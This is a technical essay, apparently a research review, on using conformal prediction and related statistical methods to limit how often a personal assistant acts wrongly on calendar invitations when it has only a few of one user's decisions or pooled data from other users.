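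The method limits how often the system drops a correct answer that the person had proposed and how often it fails to supply one that she had missed. It keeps a separate threshold for each error rate and adjusts both after every problem, once the true answer is known. It doesn't assume exchangeability or anything about how the person behaves. But it guarantees only long-run frequencies over the problems, and someone has to reveal the true answer each time, which rarely happens when an assistant declines a meeting without asking.

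### Ninety per cent coverage, 25% wrong actions

Coverage is measured over every decision, including those the assistant asks about. Suppose it handles 100 invitations at 90% coverage, and ten of the prediction sets miss the user's choice. It acts without asking when a set contains a single option, which happens 40 times, and asks about the other 60. If all ten misses are among the 40, a quarter of the actions it takes without asking are wrong. The other 60 sets all contain the user's choice, but she makes those decisions herself, so their coverage doesn't make the assistant's actions safer.

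| Sets with a single option | Highest possible error rate among actions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

The less often the assistant acts, the weaker the guarantee becomes for the times it does.

With only two possible answers, this worst case is the normal case. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, proved that the error rate among single-option sets is then

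(ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-option sets,

where ε is the permitted miss rate. A set with both answers can't miss, and an empty set always does, so all the remaining misses must be in the single-option sets. If the user can only accept or decline, no sets are empty and 40% have one option, the error rate is 25%. With three answers, a two-option set can also miss, so the formula gives an upper limit. The result is exact for a version of conformal prediction that breaks ties at random and learns the answer after each prediction. For split conformal prediction, it also depends on how far the coverage from one calibration sample is from the target.

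The formula lets a developer estimate the error rate without knowing any new answers. Suppose an assistant with two possible answers and a 10% miss rate has processed 200 invitations and produced four empty sets and 100 single-option sets. The developer should expect 20 misses. The four empty sets are all misses, so about 16 of the 100 single-option sets are wrong.

A set can be empty if the cutoff is so strict that no answer passes. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign that the case is unfamiliar, and a set containing every answer as a sign that it is ambiguous. The assistant should ask in both cases, using an open question if the invitation is unfamiliar and offering a choice between answers if it is ambiguous. Empty sets also limit how often an assistant can act. In one of the paper's tests, no more than about 40% of cases had single-option sets at any permitted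 miss rate, because making the sets smaller eventually emptied them.

A user who wants the assistant to be wrong at most 5% of the time when it acts without asking could ask for 98% coverage. If 40% of the sets still had one option, the error rate for those sets would be at most 0.02/0.40, or 5%. But higher coverage makes the sets larger, so fewer would have one option. Coverage of 98% also requires at least 49 calibration decisions.

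The misses can also fall mostly on one answer. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets, on subjects such as fraud and disease, in which one of two answers was rarer. Ordinary conformal prediction met its overall coverage target, but its sets sometimes included the rare answer in less than 1% of the cases where that answer was correct. Calibrating separately for each answer raised coverage of the rare one by 61.7 percentage points on average.

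That remedy needs more data than one user supplies. If "propose another time" appears three times among the 20 calibration decisions, 90% coverage for that answer requires the fourth lowest score, but there are only three. The assistant must therefore include "propose another time" in every set, so it would always have to ask before accepting or declining a meeting.

### Limiting wrong actions directly

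Conformal abstention calibrates the threshold for acting instead of a list. One version uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. For each threshold, it counts the wrong actions the threshold would have caused in the calibration data, adds one, and divides by n + 1. The assistant uses the lowest threshold whose result is within the limit. Among the thresholds tried on the 20 invitations, 0.8 would have caused one wrong action, which gives (1 + 1)/21, or 9.5%, and 0.6 would have caused three, which gives 19%. With a limit of 10%, the assistant should therefore use 0.8.

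But this 10% is again a share of all invitations. If the assistant acts on 60% of them, up to 17% of its actions could be wrong. The method is simple because raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong actions. A higher threshold can still increase the error rate among actions, if it removes a larger share of the right actions than of the wrong ones.

A developer can still test that rate directly. Angelopoulos and Bates use a similar method for a system that rejects unfamiliar inputs and must be reliable on the rest. To test for an error rate of at most 10%, the developer gives each wrong action a value of 0.9, each right action −0.1 and each question zero. The error rate is at most 10% exactly when the average value over all decisions is zero or less. At a threshold of 0.8, one wrong action and 11 right ones add up to −0.2, so the sample just passes. This is very weak evidence,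 because an assistant with a true error rate of 10% would make at most one mistake in 12 actions 66% of the time. The binomial bounds used to certify a threshold are limited by the same shortage of data.

Conformal selection chooses cases from a batch while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong choices among those selected. Jin and Candès introduced it in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) for problems such as choosing which drug candidates to test. For the assistant, selecting an invitation means acting on it.

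Suppose ten invitations are waiting and the user will accept a false discovery rate of 10%. For each invitation, the assistant assumes its prediction is wrong and computes a p-value to test that assumption. The p-value is the number of wrong calibration predictions that scored at least as high as this prediction, plus one, divided by 21. A small p-value means that wrong predictions rarely score so high.

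The assistant then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of the ten p-values is at most k × 0.10/10, then acts on the k invitations with the smallest p-values. Suppose six invitations score higher than every wrong calibration prediction. Each has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, which is below the limit of 0.06 for k = 6. If the next two have p-values of 0.095 and the last two 0.19, all four are above their limits, so the assistant acts on six invitations and asks about four.

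The procedure in effect estimates the share of the assistant's actions that are mistakes. A p-value of 0.048 means that, out of ten invitations, about 0.48 are expected to have a wrong prediction with a score this high. The assistant acts on six invitations, so the estimated share is 0.48 out of six, or 8%. If only four invitations had scored this high, the estimate would have been 12%, and the assistant would have had to ask about all ten.

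*SafeImpute* (2026), which applies conformal selection to gaps in clinical records, explains that the limit holds for finite samples if the data are exchangeable. Conformal selection suits an assistant that collects invitations and deals with them each evening better than one that must reply at once. With a batch of one, the false discovery rate is the probability that the assistant acts and is wrong, because a batch with no actions counts as having no mistakes. An assistant that acts on 40% of such batches could again be wrong in 25% of its actions. This matters less with larger batches, but few people receive dozens of invitations a day.

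*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) instead builds prediction sets whose coverage holds for the cases that a selection rule selects. In the simplest case, the assistant considers acting only when its confidence is at least 0.8, and the developer calibrates on the 12 past decisions that meet this condition. The coverage then applies to the invitations on which the assistant might act. But if some of these invitations still have two options in their sets and the assistant asks about those, the single-option sets can again have a higher miss rate than the rest.

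### Choosing from a short list

KnowNo's success guarantee also depends on the person who answers. Ren and colleagues assume that this person picks the correct option if it is on the list and stops the robot if it isn't. They leave human error to future work.

If the user sometimes picks the wrong option, her mistakes add to the sets' misses. Suppose the sets miss 10% of the time, the assistant asks her a question for 60% of invitations, and she answers 5% of those questions wrong. The failure rate could reach 10% + 0.6 × 5%, or 13%. But some misses are harmless. When a list of two leaves out her choice, she can still give it if the assistant also offers "something else". Without that option, she may settle for one of the two listed answers.

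An assistant that learns from such an answer records a miss as a success. If it later calibrates on that record, the cutoff becomes stricter and the shorter lists leave out her real choice more often. Asking an open question now and then would give the developer some answers that the list hasn't influenced.

According to Singh and colleagues, Straitouri and colleagues showed that giving experts conformal prediction sets narrows their choices and improves the joint performance of person and machine. Noorani and colleagues tested their method with paid volunteers on a picture-reasoning task and with a language model in place of the human in medical diagnosis. When they tightened or loosened the limits on what the system could leave out, people's accuracy changed in predictable ways.

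These tasks had a correct answer that the system could help people find. A doctor can learn something new from a list of likely diagnoses, but a list of replies to an invitation mostly shows the user what she has done before. It can save her time and may remind her of an option she had forgotten. But if changing a list changes people's answers to picture puzzles, it may also change which meetings she accepts. The assistant would then be partly causing the choices it is supposed to predict.

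## What can be guaranteed from a few dozen of one user's decisions?

The conformal prediction guarantee holds for any number of calibration decisions. With a 90% target and eight decisions, the cutoff should be the ninth lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set must contain every option. This set always includes the user's choice, but the assistant always asks, and it could offer the same guarantee with no calibration data.

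The assistant needs at least 9 calibration decisions to leave any answer off the list at a 90% target, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. With exactly that many decisions, the cutoff is the highest score, so the user's most surprising answer determines it. If the predictor gave that answer a probability of 2%, every answer with at least 2% stays on the list, and the assistant still asks about almost everything.

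These minimums apply separately to each group that gets its own guarantee. If "propose another time" makes up 15% of the user's answers, the assistant needs about 60 calibration decisions to collect nine examples of it. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, advises against having fewer than about 100 examples in a typical category. Collecting that many examples of this answer would take more than 600 decisions.

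### The coverage one user actually gets

With 20 calibration decisions and a 90% target, the average coverage is 90.5%, but a single user's coverage depends on which 20 decisions the assistant used to set its cutoff. If the cutoff is the *k*th lowest of *n* scores, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*, a result that Vovk traces to work on tolerance regions in the 1940s. Here the distribution is Beta(19, 2).

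The reason is easiest to see with percentiles. Suppose a developer could rank each calibration score against all the decisions the user might ever make. A cutoff at the 82nd percentile would cover 82% of them. If the decisions are independent and come from an unchanging source, the 20 percentiles are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the coverage is the 19th lowest. It falls below 82% only if at least 19 of the 20 do, which has probability

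20 × 0.82¹⁹ × 0.18 + 0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.10.

So one user in ten gets coverage below about 82%, and one in twenty gets below about 78%. About a quarter of users get more than 95%, so they see longer lists and more questions than they needed.

| Calibration decisions | Chance of coverage below 90% | One user in ten gets less than | One user in twenty gets less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39% | 77% | 72% |
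| 20 | 39% | 82% | 78% |
| 50 | 43% | 85% | 83% |
| 100 | 45% | 86% | 85% |
| 500 | 48% | 88% | 88% |

More data reduces how far a user's coverage falls short of 90%, but it raises the chance of a shortfall towards one half, because the average coverage moves closer to 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) reports that with 30 decisions, the chance of coverage below 80% is still about 4%.

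The Beta distribution is exact only if no two scores are equal. Language models often output round numbers for confidence, so an assistant built on one may produce many ties. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with ties the Beta distribution is a lower bound. Ties can therefore make the coverage higher than in the table but not lower, though the lists are then usually longer.

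A company with 10,000 such users could truthfully advertise 90% coverage while about 1,000 of them got less than 82%. None of those users could detect the shortfall from her own calibration data, because 19 of the 20 calibration scores always lie at or below the cutoff, however good or bad the cutoff is. She would need new decisions, and the results on those would also vary by chance. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) points out that finite samples matter both in calibration and in checking. Over the next 20 invitations, the user should expect about two misses, with a 9% chance of five or more, compared with 4% if her coverage were exactly 90.5%.

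A shortfall in coverage can raise the error rate more among the cases where the assistant acts than across all cases. If the assistant acts on the 40% of sets that contain a single option, a miss rate of 18% instead of 10% across all sets raises the highest possible error rate among its actions from 25% to 45%.

### How long a clean record must be

A user who cares about wrong actions needs an upper bound on the error rate among the assistant's actions, and the binomial bound provides one without using prediction sets. Assuming the developer fixed the threshold beforehand, the table shows how many past actions with known answers the assistant needs before the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is within her limit.

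| Mistakes on record | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

If the assistant has made no errors, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of actions. Only decisions that the assistant would have made alone count as actions. If it would act on 60% of decisions, it needs about 98 decisions to collect 59 actions, which takes about ten weeks for a user who receives ten invitations a week.

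A good assistant will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 2%, well below a 5% limit, it has only a 30% chance of completing 59 actions without a mistake. The user could instead allow one mistake in 93 actions, but a longer test means more questions and more time for her habits to change.

In the invitation example, the assistant made no mistakes in seven actions at a threshold of 0.9, which gives an upper bound of 35% on its error rate. At a threshold of 0.8, it made one mistake in 12 actions, which gives a bound of 34%. Even if it had acted on all 20 calibration decisions and got every one right, the bound would be 14%. Without further assumptions, no method that relies only on these 20 decisions can certify a 5% error rate at this confidence level.

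The permission study has the same problem. At the strict threshold, Wu and colleagues' hybrid predictor acted on 25.9% of decisions, or about 11 per person. If all 11 are right, the upper bound on the predictor's error rate for that person is 24%. If one is wrong, it is 36%. The predictor's average accuracy on these actions was 94.4%, so even if everyone were equally predictable, only about half of users would see no errors. To support a 5% limit, a user would have to supply about 228 decisions, more than five times the average in the study.

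### When twenty decisions are really four

Even the 24% is optimistic, because it depends on the 11 actions being independent, and several could come from one request. Wu and colleagues also found that many participants gave the same answer throughout an area of life. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and in the smart home, and between 32% and 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel.

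The bound depends on whether the predictor's mistakes cluster, and uniform answers make that likely. A predictor that wrongly classifies someone as relaxed about financial data may mispredict her decisions about her bank details, tax status and account number together. Suppose the 11 actions came from five requests, and the predictions within each request were either all right or all wrong. There would then be five independent successes instead of 11, and the upper bound would be 45%.

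Clustering also affects prediction sets, because dependence between calibration decisions changes the distribution of coverage, as Ramos and colleagues explain. In an extreme case, the 20 calibration invitations came in four batches of five, and every invitation in a batch got the same score because the user was in the same mood. The 19th lowest score is then the highest of the four batch scores. For an invitation from a new batch, average coverage falls to 80%, below the 90% target, and one user in ten gets less than 56%. The marginal guarantee fails here because an invitation from a new batch isn't exchangeable with the old ones. A developer should therefore count separate occasions, which are far fewer than invitations for a user who clears her inbox once a week.

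### Stricter cutoffs

One remedy is to choose a cutoff that gives enough coverage for nearly every calibration sample. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) developed a method for doing this in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, for engineering models where each test can be expensive. The user or developer sets a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the method uses the Beta distribution to find the lowest cutoff that satisfies both. With 100 calibration decisions, a minimum coverage of 90% and 95% confidence, the cutoff is the 96th lowest score, compared with the 91st under the ordinary method. The two cutoffs converge as the data grow.

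Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses the same distribution and reports how much the correction helps. With 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, the ordinary cutoff has a 43% chance of giving too little coverage. Zwart allowed a 10% chance, and the correction reduced it from 43% to 3%. The reduction was larger than required because the cutoff must be one of the 50 scores, and the next lower score had an 11% chance of giving too little coverage.

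With 20 decisions, the strictest cutoff the correction can set is the highest calibration score, which gives a 95% chance of coverage above 86%, or an 88% chance of coverage above 90%. If a user wanted 90% coverage with 95% confidence, Zwart's method would return no cutoff. She would need at least 29 decisions, the same number as for an error-free record at a 10% error limit, because the calculation is the same.

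A stricter cutoff makes the assistant ask more questions. In the running example, the highest calibration score was 0.95, so the strictest cutoff keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.05. For the supplier's meeting on Thursday, it keeps all three answers, so the assistant asks about an invitation that it declined by itself under the ordinary cutoff.

Zwart measured this increase in set size on Tox21, a collection of chemical toxicity tests with two possible labels. The average set grew from 1.41 to 1.54 labels. If no sets were empty, the share of cases with both labels, where an assistant would ask, rose from 41% to 54%. An older worst-case correction raised the average to 1.78. Cruder bounds are a particular problem with little data. The simplest formula in Vovk's paper needs more than 150 calibration decisions to give the guarantee that the exact calculation gives with 29.

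Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest lowering the minimum coverage or the confidence level if the prediction sets become too large to be useful. A developer can also keep the same cutoff and report the coverage and confidence it provides. For 20 decisions, "at least 78% coverage, with 95% confidence" is a weaker guarantee than "90% coverage on average", but it is more informative to this user about her own assistant.

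### Using all forty decisions

Instead of setting 20 decisions aside, full conformal prediction uses all 40 for both fitting and calibration. For each new invitation, it works as follows:

1. Add the invitation to the record with one possible answer, such as "accept".
2. Refit the predictor on all 41 decisions and calculate a score for each.
3. With a 90% target, keep "accept" on the list if the new invitation's score isn't among the four highest.
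4. Repeat for "decline" and "propose another time".

If the 41 decisions are exchangeable, the user's choice is on the list with probability at least 37/41, or 90.2%. This guarantee also requires the predictor to treat all the decisions alike. A language model given them as examples can be sensitive to their order, so the developer should shuffle them each time.

Jackknife+ needs less refitting when invitations keep arriving. It fits 40 predictors, each leaving out a different decision, and scores each decision with the predictor fitted without it. It then compares a new invitation's possible answers with those 40 scores. Its worst-case guarantee is weaker, at 80% coverage for a 90% target, although coverage in practice is usually close to 90%.

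The main benefit of both methods is a better predictor, because it learns from 40 examples instead of 20. Vovk expected full conformal prediction to produce noticeably smaller sets for this reason, but mentioned reports that split conformal does just as well. Unlucky users benefit less. If full conformal prediction with 40 decisions behaved like split conformal with 40 calibration decisions, one user in twenty would get less than 82% coverage, instead of less than 78%.

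Even that comparison is not guaranteed, because the Beta distribution applies to split conformal prediction. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) noted that nobody had comparable finite-sample results for other methods. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), such results can now be established for full conformal prediction and jackknife+ if the fitting method is stable, meaning that adding or removing one example barely changes the predictions. Stability is doubtful when the assistant has 40 examples and one of them may be the only invitation from a client.

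A developer can also leave out one decision at a time to estimate how often the assistant will act and how often it will be wrong. Zwart compared such estimates with results on separate data. In one toxicity test, wrong single-label sets for the more common label made up 7.3% of cases in the leave-one-out estimate and 7.0% in the separate data. Zwart recommends the method only for planning, because the estimates have no comparable guarantee. With 40 decisions, the estimates are still a sensible way to compare predictors before the assistant starts acting.

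### Adding a prior

A Bayesian developer starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the error rate before seeing any of the user's decisions, and updates it as decisions arrive. The simplest prior treats every error rate as equally likely. After *k* mistakes in *n* actions, the estimated rate is then (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the Laplace estimate. After 11 actions without a mistake, it is 1/13, or 7.7%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 22%. This is only slightly lower than the binomial bound of 24%, because the prior has the same effect on the bound as one more action without a mistake.

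An informative prior can lower the bound much more. Suppose the developer believes that assistants like this one are wrong in about 5% of their actions and uses a Beta(1, 19) prior. After 11 clean actions, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 9.5%. The calculation is the same as for 30 clean actions, but 19 of them come from the prior. The prior alone already puts the rate below 15% with the same probability, and knowing this would probably make the user less impressed by the 9.5%.

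The prior does most harm to users who are unusually hard to predict. If the assistant's true error rate for one user is 30%, it will make about three mistakes in 11 actions. With the Beta(1, 19) prior, the developer would then estimate the rate at 13% and be 95% sure that it is below 24%, which excludes the true rate. The binomial bound for three mistakes in 11 is 56%, which is too high to justify letting the assistant act, so the developer would correctly hold it back for this user.

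## Can other people's decisions make up for the missing data?

A company with thousands of users could use their decisions to form a prior for a new user's error rate, train the predictor and set the cutoff. Training on them is fairly safe, because a conformal guarantee holds however bad the predictor is. Using them to set the cutoff is riskier, because the guarantee then applies to users in general rather than to the one the assistant works for.

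### Why a pooled record isn't exchangeable

Suppose five people have each answered 100 invitations, and a developer treats the 500 answers as one record. One person's decisions resemble each other, and in the extreme case she is equally hard to predict every time, so her 100 scores are almost identical. With a 90% target, the cutoff is the 451st lowest of the 500 scores, which belongs to the least predictable of the five. A sixth person has a one in six chance of being less predictable than all five, and the sets would then miss nearly all her choices. Average coverage is therefore about 83%, instead of the 90% that 500 exchangeable decisions would have guaranteed.

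*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the example of a study that recruits several children from each of several classrooms. Children in the same class tend to be alike, so a child from a new class isn't exchangeable with the children in the study. For decisions grouped by person, the simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen decision from each person. That restores exchangeability if the people themselves are exchangeable, but it reduces the 500 decisions to five.

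### A user with no history

Lee and colleagues keep all the data by relying on a weaker condition, hierarchical exchangeability. Under this condition, neither swapping two users' whole records nor shuffling the decisions within one user's record changes the joint distribution of the data. The new user is then like one more draw from the population of users, and her decisions can resemble each other to any degree.

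Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives every user the same total weight. With 39 existing users and a 90% target, it works as follows:

1. Use the complete records of 20 users to fit the predictor, and keep the other 19 users for calibration.
2. Give each calibration user a weight of 1/20 and divide it equally among her decisions. Someone with 40 decisions contributes 40 scores with a weight of 1/800 each, and someone with ten contributes ten scores with a weight of 1/200 each.
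3. Give the remaining 1/20 to an infinite score, which stands in for the new user.
4. Set the cutoff at the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%.
5. For the new user's invitation, keep every answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

The weights follow from how the new decision arises. In effect, one of the 20 users is drawn at random, each equally likely, and then one of her decisions is drawn at random. If one calibration user had supplied 820 of 1,000 decisions, her decisions would largely determine an ordinary pooled cutoff, but here they have a combined weight of 5%, the same as any other user's.

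Lee and colleagues prove that average coverage is at least 90%. If no two scores are equal, it is also at most 90% plus 2/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration users. This upper limit falls from 100% with 19 users, where the lists may be much longer than necessary, to 91% with 199.

The minimum sample sizes from the single-user case now apply to the number of users, so a 90% target requires at least nine calibration users. Eight users with 10,000 decisions each aren't enough, because they provide only eight examples of how users differ.

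The "drawn at random" condition is hard for a real product to meet. If the calibration users are a company's own staff, or the enthusiasts who signed up first, a later customer is not a random draw from the same population. The condition also rules out changes in a user's habits over time, since her early and late decisions must be interchangeable.

### What a 90% average can hide

Suppose 90% of users get 95% coverage and the other 10% get 50%. Average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, or 90.5%, so the assistant meets a 90% target. But for users in the second group, half the lists leave out the option they would choose. If 40% of such a user's lists contained a single option, all of those could be among the half that miss. Every action the assistant took for her would then be wrong, and the average guarantee would still hold.

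An average limits how many users can have a high miss rate. If the average miss rate is at most 10%, no more than 20% of users can have a miss rate of 50% or higher. But 20% of users is still a lot of people, and the average doesn't identify them. Wu and colleagues found large differences between users in their permission study.

Lee and colleagues' second method penalises such extremes by controlling the average of the squared miss rates. In the example, that average is 0.027, whereas a miss rate of 10% for everybody would give 0.01. In their simulations, the method kept miss rates uniformly low, but it made the ranges much wider when the fitted model was poor and only slightly wider when it was accurate. The method also needs several independent answers to the same case, and a user rarely gets the same invitation twice.

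It would be better to guarantee 90% coverage in every individual case, but no useful method can do this without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues cite proofs of this by Vovk and colleagues, Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues. The theorem applies when features vary continuously, so that every exact combination of features has probability zero. If the answer is a number and a method guarantees 90% coverage for every combination, whatever the distribution of the data, its ranges must be infinitely wide.

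Suppose the possible answers to an invitation are "accept", "decline" and "propose another time", and the assistant sees an invitation unlike any in the record, for which every sign points to "decline". People might answer all other invitations exactly as they do now but accept this one and any nearly identical to it. The record would almost certainly be the same in either case, so the assistant can't tell which is true. To meet a 90% guarantee in both cases, its list must include "accept" at least 90% of the time. The same holds for the other two answers, so the list must contain at least 2.7 of the three answers on average, and lists built from random scores can achieve the same average.

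An atypical user is in the same position as that invitation. Other people's records can't rule out that she is an exception, however many the developer has, so they can't support a guarantee for her in particular. But with nine or more exchangeable decisions of her own, ordinary conformal prediction gives her 90% coverage on average over her calibration samples and invitations, even if nobody else is like her. The theorem rules out only the stronger guarantee of 90% coverage for each kind of invitation she receives.

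### A user with a few decisions

Hierarchical conformal prediction handles a user's first decision and doesn't use any she has already made. A developer also can't simply add her 20 decisions to the calibration data. The guarantee requires her record to be exchangeable with other people's, but hers stops at 20 because she is new, while theirs vary in length.

Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, solve this by lending her the length of someone else's record. Suppose there are 50 other users with 40 decisions each. In the version they used for their experiments, the method works as follows:

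1. Choose the half of the users whose records are longer than hers but closest in length, breaking ties at random. These 25 are candidates for calibration, and the other 25 train a general predictor.
2. Pick one of the 25 candidates at random as a donor, remove that person from the calibration data, and treat the new user as if she too had 40 decisions, 20 of them still unknown.
3. Use ten decisions from the new user and ten from each remaining candidate to adjust the general predictor to that person.
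4. Calibrate on the remaining decisions, with the same total weight for every person and an infinite score for each unknown decision.

Mallick and colleagues predict numbers, and adjust the general prediction by averaging it with the person's own past average. For invitations, a developer could average probabilities instead. If the general predictor gives "decline" a probability of 0.60 and the user declined nine of her first ten invitations, their formula gives her own record a weight of 10/35, and the adjusted probability of "decline" is 0.69.

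Mallick and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% on average over users. The new user's own scores contribute little to this guarantee. She and the 24 calibration users each have a weight of 4%, and only ten of her 30 remaining decisions are known, so her scores make up 1.3% of the total. Her history matters mainly because it improves the predictions. In a simulation with 20 groups of 21 observations and a 90% target, 20 observations from the new group reduced the average width of the ranges from 34.2 to 13.6. Without the adjustment in step 3, the width fell only to 26.7.

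They also tested the method on the incomes of recent immigrants in 212 areas of California, treating each area as a user. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 reference areas and one test area, and predicted the income of one more person in the test area.

| Incomes already known in the area | Average width of the range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $523,195 | 98.3% |
| 5 | $315,773 | 97.0% |
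| 10 | $247,714 | 96.3% |
| 15 | $200,557 | 95.0% |
| 20 | $174,906 | 93.8% |

Conformal prediction within the test area alone gave infinite ranges until 20 incomes were known, because it used half of them for fitting, which left fewer than nine for calibration. At 20, its ranges averaged $211,223. Combining the two sources therefore worked better than using either one, and the first five local observations helped most. But a range $175,000 wide is too wide to be of much use in predicting anyone's income, and coverage was still well above the 90% target. Twenty reference areas are too few for an efficient cutoff, but a company would have many more users.

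The proof assumes that the length of a person's record is unrelated to how they decide. This is doubtful for invitations, because people with long records receive many and probably decline a larger share. Mallick and colleagues report that moderate violations of the assumption need not have a large effect in simulations, but the guarantee no longer applies when it is violated.

### Learning how to set a cutoff

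Another approach is to learn from other users how a person's first few decisions relate to the cutoff she needs. In *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021) do this with collections of similar prediction tasks, and a user can count as a task. To handle a new task, they train two models on the others. The first adapts to the new task from a handful of examples, much as the deferral system by Tailor and colleagues adapts to a new expert, and scores each possible answer. The second predicts the cutoff from the scores of those examples.

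The predicted cutoff carries no guarantee, so the developer corrects it using a separate set of calibration users. The developer predicts a cutoff for each of them, then finds the smallest amount that, when added to every cutoff, gives enough coverage on average. This average includes the new user, whose coverage is counted as zero. With 50 calibration users and a 90% target, the calibration users must therefore average 0.9 × 51/50, or 91.8%.

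Fisch and colleagues tested this on recognising new kinds of object in photographs, identifying how two things in a sentence are related, and predicting the activity of molecules. The first two tasks had ten possible answers and 16 examples of each answer. The comparison method used the same kind of learned scores but set its cutoff from the new task's examples alone.

| Task | Target | Average set size, own cutoff | Average set size, predicted cutoff |
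|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Photographs | 95% | 10.00 | 3.80 |
| Sentences | 90% | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| Sentences | 95% | 10.00 | 1.65 |

The difference is greatest at 95% because Fisch and colleagues calibrated separately for each answer. A 95% target needs at least 19 examples per answer, so with 16 the comparison method had to include all ten answers. The predicted cutoff has no such minimum and still achieved 95% coverage, which is encouraging for pooling when a user has only 16 or 20 decisions.

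The 95% is again an average, here over tasks. A user whose first 16 decisions look ordinary gets an ordinary cutoff, even if her decisions become unusual from the seventeenth on. As she makes more decisions, her own coverage approaches 95%, provided that the cutoff model becomes accurate as its data grow. The method also needs many decisions from each calibration user, because the developer has to estimate how often that user's choices fall below a given cutoff. If a company's users had each made only about 40 decisions, these estimates would be rough, although the guarantee would still hold on average over the decisions sampled.

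### When a pooled cutoff is better than her own

*A unified theory of conditional coverage* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) helps to explain what a user gains and loses from pooling. It bounds how far coverage for a particular kind of case can be from the target by adding three errors. The first comes from learning the score imperfectly, and the second from setting the cutoff with a limited sample. The third is the mismatch between the cutoff that this kind of case needs and the one that suits the calibration data as a whole, and it remains even with unlimited data.

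If the kind of case is "decisions by this user", pooling other people's decisions reduces the two errors that come from scarce data but adds a mismatch between her and them. With 20 decisions of her own and a 90% target, her coverage will typically miss the target by about six percentage points because of which decisions happened to be sampled. With 2,000 independent decisions from other people, sampling luck would account for less than one point, though the real figure would be somewhat higher because each person's decisions are alike. As a rough guide, the pooled cutoff is therefore better for her if it would give her between about 84% and 96% coverage, and otherwise her own is better.

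She can't know in advance which is true, but her 20 decisions can help show which. The developer can use them to count how often the pooled cutoff misses her choice, instead of using them to set a cutoff, as long as they played no part in fitting. Suppose the assistant abandons the pooled cutoff if it misses five or more times. The cutoff would fail this test 0.3% of the time for a user with 95% coverage and 99.4% of the time for a user with 50% coverage. The test would detect nearly all of the unlucky tenth in the earlier example. For a user with 80% coverage, the cutoff would fail only 37% of the time, so the test detects serious mismatches but misses many moderate ones.

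### Pooling without sharing the decisions

Users may not want to send their calendars to a central server. Federated methods let each participant keep its data and share only summaries. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a federated method that also tailors the cutoff to each participant.

Each of the other participants weights each of its calibration cases by how likely the case is in the target user's data relative to its own data. If the target user receives many evening invitations and a colleague receives few, the colleague's evening invitations get more weight. Each participant then calculates a weighted cutoff and sends it to a server, which combines the cutoffs, giving more weight to participants with larger effective sample sizes. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights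 divided by the sum of their squares. For example, 100 cases have an effective sample size of about 60 if half of them have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 0.1.

The experiments simulated differences between 11 participants on nine datasets, two of them synthetic. Each participant had 50 training cases and 100 calibration cases, and the target was 90%. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the datasets.

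| Calibration method | Average coverage | Typical distance from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Own 100 cases only | 89.2–89.8% | 2.5–2.7 points |
| Pooled, ignoring differences | 84.2–90.2% | 1.4–5.8 points |
| Pooled and personalised | 90.3–92.0% | 1.6–2.9 points |

In theory, the first method's average should be slightly above 90%, so differences of less than a percentage point in this table mean little. The much larger drop to 84.2%, on data about the strength of concrete, shows how far coverage can fall when a method pools data from participants who differ without accounting for their differences. On seven of the nine datasets, personalised pooling kept coverage closer to the target than using only a participant's own data did.

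Pooling made the prediction sets slightly larger than those from a participant's own data on every dataset, partly because coverage was higher. On photographs with ten possible labels, the average set contained nine of them, so an assistant would have to ask about almost everything. Each participant had 100 calibration cases, five times as many as the user in the running example, so that user has more to gain from pooling.

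Vejling and colleagues allow participants to receive different cases but assume that the same case has the same distribution of answers for everyone. This assumption is a more basic problem for a personal assistant. It is reasonable for concrete, whose strength doesn't depend on who tests it, but one user accepts an eight o'clock call that another declines. Weights calculated from the invitations alone can't correct for that difference. Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee requires accurate weights and becomes exact only as the amount of calibration data grows without limit.

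### Guarantees for groups

A developer can guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance, such as freelancers, parents of young children or evening invitations. This is stronger than a guarantee averaged over everyone but weaker than one for each person. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because each group is large enough to appear repeatedly in the data.

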